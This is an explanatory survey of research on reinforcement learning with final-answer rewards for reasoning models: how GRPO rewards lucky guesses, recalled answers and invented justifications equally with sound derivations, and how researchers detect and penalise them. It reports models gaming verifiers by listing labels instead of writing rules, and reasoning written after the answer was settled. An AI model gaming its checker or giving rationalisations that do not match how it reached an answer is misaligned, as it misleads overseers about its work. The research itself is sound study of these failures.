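# Penalising correct answers reached by shortcuts in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

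## How rewarding the final answer treats sound and unsound reasoning alike

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program grades the attempts, and training then makes highly graded attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and in most versions the program grades only the final answer.

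When only the final answer is graded, a model that guesses correctly, recalls the answer from earlier training, or reaches it through an invalid argument earns the same reward as one that derives it validly. Several research groups have proposed ways to find these responses and make them less likely, either by lowering their reward or by ranking them below correct responses with better reasoning. The benefit of doing so depends on how ordinary training treats correct answers with bad reasoning.

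### From a question to an update

Training starts with the model independently sampling a group of responses to a question. Each response, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete output, including both the reasoning and the final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) both use eight responses per question. Other projects use far more.

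A checker extracts the final answer from each response and tests it. It checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known result, a program passes its tests, or a search agent's answer contains the right fact. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, describes the idea as "check the destination, skip the path". This is practical because for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but anyone with the answer key can check the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls even this check brittle, because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in an unexpected format. Developers therefore often add symbolic simplification to the comparison.

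The result of the check is the reward. In its simplest form, for response i,

R_i = 1 if the final answer is correct, and R_i = 0 if it is not.

Some implementations assign a reward of −1 to a wrong answer. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the reward generally, as depending only on whether the final answer is correct, whatever values are used.

A raw reward is a poor guide to how much the model should change. Nearly every response to an easy question earns a 1, so one more of them is hardly news, whereas a correct response to a hard question is. Older algorithms handled this by training a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that second model with the average of the group, in an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each response an advantage, a signed weight that says in which direction and how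 strongly to push:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with other responses to the same question. In the original work, a trained reward model supplied the scores. RLVR replaces that model with the checker and keeps the same formula.

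The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response according to that response's advantage. All tokens in a response have the same advantage, so the update makes a faulty step in a correct response more likely, along with the good steps around it. Two safeguards limit the size of the change, but neither depends on whether the reasoning is sound. The algorithm stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling, and the original version adds a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting from a reference model.

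### Correct answers that the reasoning does not support

A grounded success is a response whose final answer is correct and follows from valid reasoning or the supplied evidence. A shortcut success also has a correct final answer, but its reasoning or evidence does not support it.

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 and a divisor can contain the factor 2 up to three times, the factor 3 up to twice and the factor 5 at most once, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 combinations. A response that gives this reasoning is a grounded success. The model could also list the divisors up to 10, remark that there must be about two dozen in all and answer 24, which would be a lucky guess.

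A model may also recall the answer if the question and its answer were in its earlier training data. Suppose its response opens with "24", then justifies this by adding the exponents, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and multiplying by 4. No such rule exists, but the number is correct. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by cutting a model's reasoning short and measuring how probable its original answer remained. Where cutting made almost no difference, they concluded that the model had effectively settled on the answer before the reasoning began, and that the written reasoning explained it after the fact.

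In a borderline case of grounded success, a model may recall the answer 24 and then write a flawless derivation, even though it did not need the derivation to find the answer. This still counts as grounded because the definition concerns whether the written reasoning supports the answer. Because of such cases, Yu and colleagues distinguish whether reasoning is easy to verify from whether it caused the answer. Reasoning that did cause the answer can also be too vague to verify.

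Sometimes the reasoning supports a different answer from the one the model gives. Jia and colleagues, who train models to reason about images, give an example in which the reasoning derives X = −11 but the final boxed answer is 10. The response earns full reward because 10 matches the reference answer.

Other questions call for evidence. A search agent asked for the year of a treaty may give the right year even though none of the pages it retrieved mentions one. In formal logic, a stricter case, a model can give the right verdict on whether a conclusion follows but submit a proof that fails. *VeriLogic* (2026) therefore scores the verdict and the proof separately, though its checks do not cover every step the model writes in ordinary language.

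Papers draw the line between sound and unsound reasoning in slightly different places. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a "flawed positive" as a response with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. They name guessing and jumps in the reasoning as typical causes, and they found such flaws in 20 to 40 per cent of the correct responses of three models. Taken literally, their definition includes a response with a harmless slip in a side remark, even if the answer follows from the rest of the response. It also excludes a response that gives only the number 24, because a response without steps has no invalid step.

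In all these cases the answer is right, and the checker correctly accepts it. A faulty checker causes a separate problem by rewarding wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a model that must judge whether a Python function is correct, when the reward can be based only on running tests. The model is rewarded for answering "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. Better tests would fix this, but they would do nothing about the invented divisor rule, because 24 is the right number of divisors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes solutions that pass verification without being genuinely correct as "the only failure mode" of RLVR, and gives weak test cases as its example. If "correct" refers to the answer, as that example suggests, the description leaves out correct answers reached by shortcuts.

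### Eight responses to one question

Suppose a model produces eight responses to the divisor question. Three are grounded successes, and two give wrong answers. The other three are shortcut successes: the lucky guess, the invented rule, and a response that counts 20 divisors and then boxes 24. All six successes receive a reward of 1 and the two wrong answers receive 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

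| Responses | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded successes | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Shortcut successes | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

The shortcut receives the same advantage as the derivation, and half of the positive advantage in this group goes to responses with unsound reasoning. A reward of −1 instead of 0 for wrong answers doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The exact values depend on how one computes the group's standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation still gives every correct response the same advantage, about +0.54, and every wrong one about −1.62.

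Responses with equal advantages can still be weighted differently in training, but the difference depends on their length, not on whether their reasoning is valid. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. A 40-token guess and a 400-token derivation therefore have the same total weight, so each token of the guess has ten times the weight of a token in the derivation. Ding and colleagues use a variant that weights all tokens in the group equally, which gives the longer response more total weight.

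Reinforcing a shortcut also takes probability away from its alternatives. Using a simplified loss with rewards of +1 and −1, Zhu and colleagues showed that an update on a correct response raises the score of the token the model chose and lowers the scores of all other possible next tokens, more so for the likelier ones. If the invented-rule response opens with "24", rewarding it makes every other opening less likely, including "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5". The grounded responses in the group receive the same advantage, but their updates work in the opposite direction. For a wrong response, the update lowers the chosen token's score and spreads the probability over the others.

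Correct responses to the same question receive the same advantage whether the model guessed or reasoned soundly, but a habit of guessing also produces wrong answers, which receive negative advantages. If guesses are correct with probability q on a question that the model answers correctly with frequency p overall, the average advantage of a guess is roughly (q − p) divided by the standard deviation. A guess that is right one time in four, on a question that the model gets right three times in four, averages about −1.15, so training discourages it. On a question that the model gets right only one time in ten, the same guess averages +0.5. Training therefore favours guessing when the model has no more reliable method, and the average advantage of a recalled answer that is always right is never negative.

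A lone correct response to a hard question also gets a large weight. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, more than four times that of a correct response in the example. If that response is a lucky guess, it still gets the largest advantage this reward can give in a group of that size.

If all eight responses are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The rewards then produce no update, whether the group contains five derivations and three shortcuts or eight shortcuts. Only the KL penalty would still act, if the developers have kept it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits that penalty and also filters its training data so that each group contains at least one correct and one incorrect response, because relative advantages are meaningful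 only in such groups. Once a model answers a question correctly by a shortcut every time, training on the final answer provides no further pressure to learn the derivation.

### Why an optimal model may still take shortcuts

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines the best possible outcome of training when the reward leaves something out. It treats text generation as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and a policy is the rule by which the model chooses. Many different texts end in the same correct answer, and a binary reward gives them all the same reward, so several quite different policies can all be optimal.

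Xu turns this into a proposition about what he calls the "clever slacker". The true reward is the sum of the training reward, which is given for a correct answer, and a missing reward, which would be given for valid reasoning. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but at some point it actually reaches, there is an action that is also optimal for the training reward and would earn more of the missing reward than the policy earns on average from there. Then the policy is not optimal for the true reward, because taking that action would lose no training reward and gain some of the missing reward. On the divisor question, for example, a model might start by writing "24" and inventing a rule, or it might start by factorising. If both always lead to 24, a model that invents a rule is optimal for the training reward but not for the true reward.

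The proof requires three assumptions. The sets of states and actions must be compact. Every finite set is compact, and a finite vocabulary with a maximum text length makes both sets finite. The next state must depend continuously on the current state and action, which also holds here because the next state is the current text plus one token. The discount factor must be less than 1, so that later rewards are worth less than earlier ones.

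The discount is a less harmless condition than the other two. If the reward arrives with the last token, discounting makes a correct short guess worth more than a correct long derivation. Xu nevertheless treats short and long correct answers as equally good under a reward for accuracy alone, which is exactly true only without a discount. GRPO applies no discount when it rewards only the final answer, so the two are equally good in the setting that matters. The discount therefore looks more like a convenience for the proof than a flaw in the idea.

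A more serious limit is that the result describes optimal policies but not how training reaches them. A policy that always derives its answers is also optimal for the training reward, and the proposition does not show that training is more likely to produce a policy that takes shortcuts. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out training dynamics, where random sampling and noisy updates keep disturbing the policy. The two policies also earn equal reward only if the shortcut succeeds as often as the derivation, which is more plausible for recalled answers than for guesses.

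Xu shows that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. Such a change can therefore favour either sound or unsound reasoning. A length penalty, which he discusses as a way to promote efficient reasoning, favours the shortest correct response, so it rewards a correct guess more than a proof. The KL penalty favours the optimal policy closest to the starting model, so it helps only if that model tended to reason soundly.

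Rewarding the derivation more than the shortcut therefore requires information that the final answer does not contain. The designer of such a method has to decide how to recognise a correct answer reached by a shortcut, whether by having another model read the reasoning or by some test of the response itself. The designer must also choose whether to compare that response with the whole group, only the other correct responses, or one particular response that solves the problem with sound reasoning. Finally, the designer has to decide how large the penalty should be. In the group of eight, the three shortcuts could end up anywhere from slightly below the derivations' +0.58 to level with the wrong answers.

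## Does training on final answers teach shortcuts?

Showing that training on final answers teaches shortcuts requires separate evidence that models reach correct answers through shortcuts, that they do so more often as training proceeds, and that the reward for correct answers causes the increase. A model may already produce many such answers before reinforcement learning starts, and their number may then rise simply because the model gets more questions right. The concern is older than the name RLVR. In 2022, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al.) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps.

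### How common flawed successes are

Ding and colleagues found flaws in 20 to 40 per cent of correct responses from three models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The models answered questions from DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the reasoning in each response was reliable. The figure therefore depends on how strict that judge is. When Ding and colleagues compared possible judges, many objected to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. They also read some of the flagged responses to find out what had gone wrong, but this does not show how often the judge was mistaken.

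They took these measurements before starting any training of their own. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base is also a base model, meaning it has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and at least a fifth of its solutions with correct answers contained a flaw. Evidently, models can reach many correct answers through flawed solutions even without RLVR.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are most common on questions that the model can barely solve. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained small models on mathematics and sorted the questions by how each model's success rate changed. They classed questions as easy if the model got them right at least 10 per cent of the time from the start. Of the rest, some improved with training. Others, which they call unlearnable, stayed below 10 per cent to the end, although the model had sometimes answered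 them correctly and earned the reward. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning in correct responses from 0 to 5, on 100 questions of each kind. Even before training, the reasoning was best on the easy questions and clearly worst on the unlearnable ones.

One of their examples asks for the volume of the region where x, y and z are non-negative and |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8. The answer is 32. The model's response describes this solid region as a square with two corners that have negative coordinates. It then calculates an area of 256 and multiplies it by one eighth, for no valid reason, to get 32.

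Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped questions by how often the model solved them. The flawed share was larger in groups with lower accuracy. They call the groups learning stages and describe the falling share as a trend over training. But the groups contain different questions, so comparing them simulates progress rather than measuring it.

### Whether they become more frequent

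In a real training run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ding and colleagues saw no such fall. Accuracy rose steadily while the share of correct responses that were flawed stayed at about 30 per cent.

Flawed successes can become more common even if their share of correct responses stays constant. Suppose that share is 30 per cent and accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Flawed successes then rise from 6 to 18 per cent of all responses, and sound ones from 14 to 42 per cent. A researcher could therefore report that flawed successes tripled or that nothing changed, depending on whether they were counted among all responses or only correct ones. Training has not favoured flawed reasoning over sound reasoning, since both have tripled, but it has not favoured sound reasoning either. Ding and colleagues think this hurts performance, because accuracy on a competition test ended up higher when they treated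 flawed successes as wrong answers.

Rewarding a flawed success doesn't always make it more frequent, either. Chen and colleagues found that, during training, reasoning improved on the learnable questions but remained poor on many of the unlearnable ones, which by definition the model kept getting wrong. They tried to help by giving every group exactly one correct response and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct responses where necessary. A lone correct response receives a large advantage, but the success rate on the unlearnable questions still lagged far behind the rate on the learnable ones. Neither groups of 64 responses nor training the model directly on correct responses from another source closed the gap. The model apparently could not learn to repeat whatever led it to 32 in the volume question. With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable questions jumped while performance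 on validation questions fell, which would fit memorisation.

The main evidence that training improves reasoning comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They were responding to a finding about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses to a question is correct. A model trained with RLVR does better than its base model when K is 1, but the base model often catches up or overtakes it when K is large. Other researchers had concluded that training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues object that a base model with hundreds of attempts will reach some correct answers through bad reasoning, and that Pass@K counts those answers as successes.

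Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. If a model produces G responses to a question, of which c have correct answers and d have correct answers with sound reasoning, then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − c choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − d choose K) / (G choose K).

In the earlier group of eight responses to the divisor question, c is 6 and d is 3. Pass@2 is therefore 0.96 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.64.

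Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each piece of reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model caught up on Pass@K but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the base model solved most problems properly within a few attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model was no better.

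The most obvious judging error, accepting flawed reasoning as sound, probably doesn't explain the AIME result. With 1,024 attempts, a question can count as solved because the judge wrongly accepted a single flawed response. The base model produces more correct answers with flawed reasoning, so this error would narrow the gap between the models. But Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so some of the gap may come from how much each model writes down.

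CoT-Pass@K can rise even if the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stays constant. In the example of accuracy rising from 20 to 60 per cent, CoT-Pass@1 triples. But in their own training run with Qwen2.5-32B, Wen and colleagues found that the fraction of correct responses with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onwards, on both easy and hard training questions. The flawed share therefore fell, which conflicts with the other group's finding that it stayed flat.

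Both studies used DAPO questions, but their models differed in size and earlier training, and they used different judges and definitions of a flaw. The difference in results may also depend on how they averaged. Wen and colleagues calculated the fraction for each question and then averaged over questions. If Ding and colleagues pooled all correct responses, their share could stay flat while reasoning improved. Suppose a model starts with 100 correct responses, all to easy questions, and 30 of them are flawed. Later it gives 200 correct responses to easy questions, 40 of them flawed, and 50 to hard questions, 35 of them flawed. The flawed share on easy questions has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent, but the pooled share is 75 out of 250, still 30 per cent. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference between the studies.

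The two groups agree that some correct answers still rest on flawed reasoning after training. After 180 steps, the model in Wen and colleagues' run answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. This is expected if training doesn't update the model when all the answers sampled for a question are correct.

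### Why sound reasoning should win on average, and where guesses still gain

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the reward ignores it. Let α be the probability that a response with sound reasoning has a correct answer, β the same probability for a response with unsound reasoning, and s the proportion of responses with sound reasoning. The average reward is

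μ = sα + (1 − s)β.

For a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −s(α − β)/σ.

If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer (α > β), sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. The result otherwise assumes only large groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The assumption that α > β is mild, because accurate and complete reasoning should nearly always end in the right answer. Wen and colleagues concede that it may fail where a model has picked up a bias in pretraining that happens to give correct answers.

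The proof has a more important gap. It treats all unsound reasoning as one kind, with one success rate, when some kinds succeed much more often than others. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question with four options a model responds in three ways:

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Chance of a correct answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 10% | 100% | +1.97 |
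| Guess | 30% | 25% | +0.11 |
| Muddled derivation | 60% | 5% | −0.38 |

The two unsound kinds together average −0.22, as the theorem requires. But training makes guesses more likely until the model gets the question right more than a quarter of the time, and it never makes recalled answers less likely if they are always right.

How much guessing matters therefore depends on how often a guess is right, which is the subject of Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. They write the probability of a correct answer as

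p = r + (1 − r)g,

where r is the probability of getting there by reasoning and g the probability of getting there some other way. With four options, g is about 0.25. If r is 0.1, then p is 0.325, and reasoning accounts for only 31 per cent of the correct responses.

GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of √(number wrong / number correct). In a group of sixteen, a single correct response gets √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Such a large advantage makes sense on a hard open question, where a single success probably involved some rare reasoning. But sixteen blind guesses at a question with four options would produce four correct answers on average, so one success there is no evidence of reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage".

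The fifteen wrong responses offset the large weight on the lucky guess, because each gets about −0.26, which adds up to −3.87. If all sixteen responses are guesses, the update makes the lucky option more likely and the others less likely, but it doesn't encourage guessing overall, so the large weight mostly adds noise. Training steadily favours guessing only when guesses succeed more often than the model's other responses, as in the table.

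Wang and colleagues describe three cases, of which multiple-choice questions are the plainest. They also find limited answer sets in MATH, a standard training set of about 7,500 problems that call for free-form answers. Almost 56 per cent of these problems have answers in a form they class as bounded, such as a small whole number or a simple fraction. The label is generous, because a random guess would rarely be right even on these problems. About 24 per cent of the problems have a whole-number answer between −10 and 10, which a random guess from that range would match 4.8 per cent of the time. For nearly all the remaining bounded problems, they put the chance at 1 per cent or less. Wang and colleagues also state that a model choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6 per cent, but that must be the proportion of problems that have one of those ten answers. Such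 a model would score about 2 per cent, and one that always answers "2", the best single choice, would score 2.69 per cent.

Their remaining case is a search agent, which can reach the same answer through many sequences of searches and receives the same reward for each. They count redundant and invalid searches as a form of guessing. This is a loose use of the word, since an agent that searches four times when one search would be enough may still have found a page that supports its answer.

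To test the idea, Wang and colleagues gave every correct response the same weight, regardless of how many others in its group were correct, and scaled the weights of wrong responses to balance. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored about 6 percentage points higher than with GRPO on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and 3 points lower on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers. These results fit their account, but they did not count how many correct responses in these runs were guesses. In their examples, the GRPO-trained model derives the right result and then chooses the wrong letter, whereas a lucky guess gives the right letter without a correct derivation.

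### Changing the checker

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on cause, because they trained the same model with two different checkers. In their task, a model receives facts about a set of trains, such as each train's cars and their colours. Each train is labelled eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, for instance that a train goes east if it has a red car.

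The usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains and tests whether it gives the right labels, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification. Comparing the model's rule with a reference rule instead would reject good answers, because many differently written rules are logically equivalent. But a model can pass the extensional test without finding any rule, by listing the labels, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". GPT-5-mini did this on one task. On another, GPT-5 wrote the list in the form of a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

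Helff and colleagues detect such lists with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename all the trains and cars in the task, then apply the model's original output to the renamed version. "Train0" might become "t1", but a red car stays red. A real rule still works, because the relations between trains, cars and colours are unchanged, but a list fails because its names no longer refer to anything. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

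Each model was tested on 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The table shows most of the results, including how many of the 250 hardest tasks each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | presumed | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | presumed | 32 | 23% |
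| GPT-5-mini, low effort | presumed | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | presumed | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-5 chat | presumed not | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | presumed not | 0 | 2% |

Two smaller Ministral models and three versions of GPT-4 took no shortcuts either. Over 90 per cent of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5-nano is the extreme case. With the usual checker, it would appear to solve about 77 per cent of the hardest tasks, but it found a real rule for only 3 per cent.

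Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took shortcuts had this training, though this is only presumed for the GPT models because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them. But two of the OLMo models had RLVR and took no shortcuts. Two comparisons within model families are more informative than the comparison between families. OLMo-3.1 32B had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B, and only OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts. As its reasoning effort increased, GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts and also solved more tasks properly.

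These models differ in too many ways to settle the cause, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the usual checker and the other using the checker with renamed objects. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score from the usual checker then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end it was about 3.5 points higher. No gap appeared for the copy trained with renamed objects.

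The experiment is narrow, with one run for each checker, one small model and one kind of puzzle. It is still a good one, because the copies had the same starting point and the same tasks, so the reward is the obvious explanation for the result. However, the problem it explains is slightly different from shortcuts to correct answers. A list of labels is not a rule, so the usual checker was accepting wrong answers, and a better checker was enough to solve the problem. The experiment shows that training will find and exploit a way to earn the reward without the intended reasoning, but not how often such a way exists when the answer is correct.

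### Changing what the task requires

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed and changed the task. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on pictures of labelled points in a coordinate system. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the model has to find the right point before reading its value. After 30 training steps, accuracy on new and more crowded pictures had risen by 0.323 on average, from 0.425.

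Ye and colleagues then repeated the training with a caption of the picture added to each prompt, so that the model could work out the answer from the text. They call tasks that allow a correct answer without visual evidence "shortcut-accessible". As before, nearly all answers during training were correct. When the model was tested on the picture alone, its accuracy had risen by only 0.120. Even with a caption at test time, it did worse than the model trained without captions.

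They found something similar on Geometry3K, a public set of geometry problems with diagrams. They replaced every training diagram with a blank grey image but kept the real diagrams at test time. A model with 3 billion parameters still improved about half as much as it did when trained on real diagrams, and one with 7 billion improved 78 per cent as much. On the coordinate pictures, where the text of the question contains no clue to the answer, training on grey images produced essentially no improvement. Longer training with real diagrams also made the smaller model somewhat worse at locating named points in pictures. In two runs of 400 steps, its accuracy on that task fell from 0.455 to about 0.41, while its accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 0.175 to about 0.44.

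A response that reads the answer from a caption is a grounded success, because the caption is part of the evidence supplied. The caption experiment therefore shows the model failing to learn a skill, and involves no unsound reasoning. It still helps explain when shortcuts appear. Both versions used the same reward, but the model learned to find the point in the picture far better when it had no other way to get that reward.

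### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu and colleagues examined two other properties of reasoning, neither of which is validity. The one they call causal importance of reasoning (CIR) turns their test of cutting the reasoning short into a score. If p_k is the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

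CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer or some other one. If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get an answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

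A response can score high or low on either measure whether or not its reasoning is valid. The earlier response that opens with "24" and then uses an invented rule to justify it as 6 × 4 would have a CIR close to zero, because the model settles on 24 at the start. Its SR would probably be 1, because anyone can calculate 6 × 4 without seeing the question. A valid derivation written after a recalled answer would get the same two scores. Yu and colleagues also do not limit either measure to correct answers, so their results are not counts of correct answers reached by shortcuts.

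They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion, on tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems that programs can check. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, their main focus, CIR fell during training on 19 of 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

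In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point of intersection, and both measures went up. In a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do such tasks without written reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer directly. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 points. Written reasoning therefore did not improve accuracy on the first set of tasks, and the reward did nothing to keep it informative.

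These results need not contradict those of Wen and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. A model's reasoning can become more valid without its answer depending on that reasoning any more than before. The settings also differed. Wen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, while Yu and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model mostly on puzzles. The settings overlap in mathematical tasks that the model cannot easily do in one step, and there Yu and colleagues also found some improvement.

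They tried two remedies. For eight tasks on which both measures had collapsed, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning from o3-mini, a stronger model, with the final answers removed, and then applied ordinary RLVR. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 with no examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. Even two or eight examples helped somewhat.

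The other remedy, which needs no examples, is to add CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding either one generally improved both, with accuracy about the same as under ordinary RLVR. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also calculated SR with any restatement of the question deleted, and this stricter version improved too. On tasks the model could hardly do, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy. Wrong answers also receive the extra reward, and at the weight that worked best, a wrong response with an SR of 1 gets the same reward as a correct response with an SR of 0.

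## How a shortcut success is recognised

Yu and colleagues measured reasoning to describe how training had changed a model. A method that penalises shortcuts has to measure every correct response during training, so the measurement must take little compute as well as be accurate. Some methods have another model read the reasoning. Others change something the answer may have depended on, such as a hint or a retrieved page, and check whether the answer changes. That usually means running the model again, so some researchers estimate the result from the model's probabilities or internal state instead.

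### Reading the reasoning

A judge is a language model that receives a response, usually with the question and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a label or score. Ding and colleagues use one in FAPO. The judge often writes out an assessment first, which means generating extra text for every response.

A process reward model (PRM) receives the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a score for that step. It usually generates no text, which makes it faster, but training it requires solutions with labelled steps. The developer must also decide how to use the step scores to judge the whole response, for instance by flagging any response that contains a low-scoring step.

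Process reward models (PRMs) tend to accept too many wrong steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open model, on the PRMBench benchmark. They found that it accepted 95 per cent of the correct steps but also 69 per cent of the wrong ones, and they partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, a standard set of labelled solutions, 73 per cent of the steps are correct but only 14 per cent of the complete solutions are, because a solution with one wrong step still contains many correct ones. A PRM trained on such data can score well by accepting any step that looks plausible.

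Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. If the PRM gives them scores s⁺ and s⁻, the usual pointwise loss and the pairwise loss are

pointwise: −log s⁺ − log(1 − s⁻)

pairwise: −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To compare the losses, Agrawal and colleagues trained the same PRM further on the same steps with each of them. Pointwise training left a false-positive rate of 67.26 per cent, meaning that the PRM still accepted that share of wrong steps. Pairwise training brought it down to 61.75 per cent. The test set is evidently PRMBench, since the starting rate of 69.34 per cent is the one they report there.

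Pointwise and pairwise losses treat a wrong step differently when it is mostly sound but ends in an arithmetic slip. Suppose the process reward model (PRM) gives this step 0.80 and gives a correct step that shares its sound reasoning 0.85. The pointwise loss treats 0.80 as a large error and pushes it towards zero, which also lowers the score of the shared reasoning. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 0.05, so it widens the gap and can leave both scores high.

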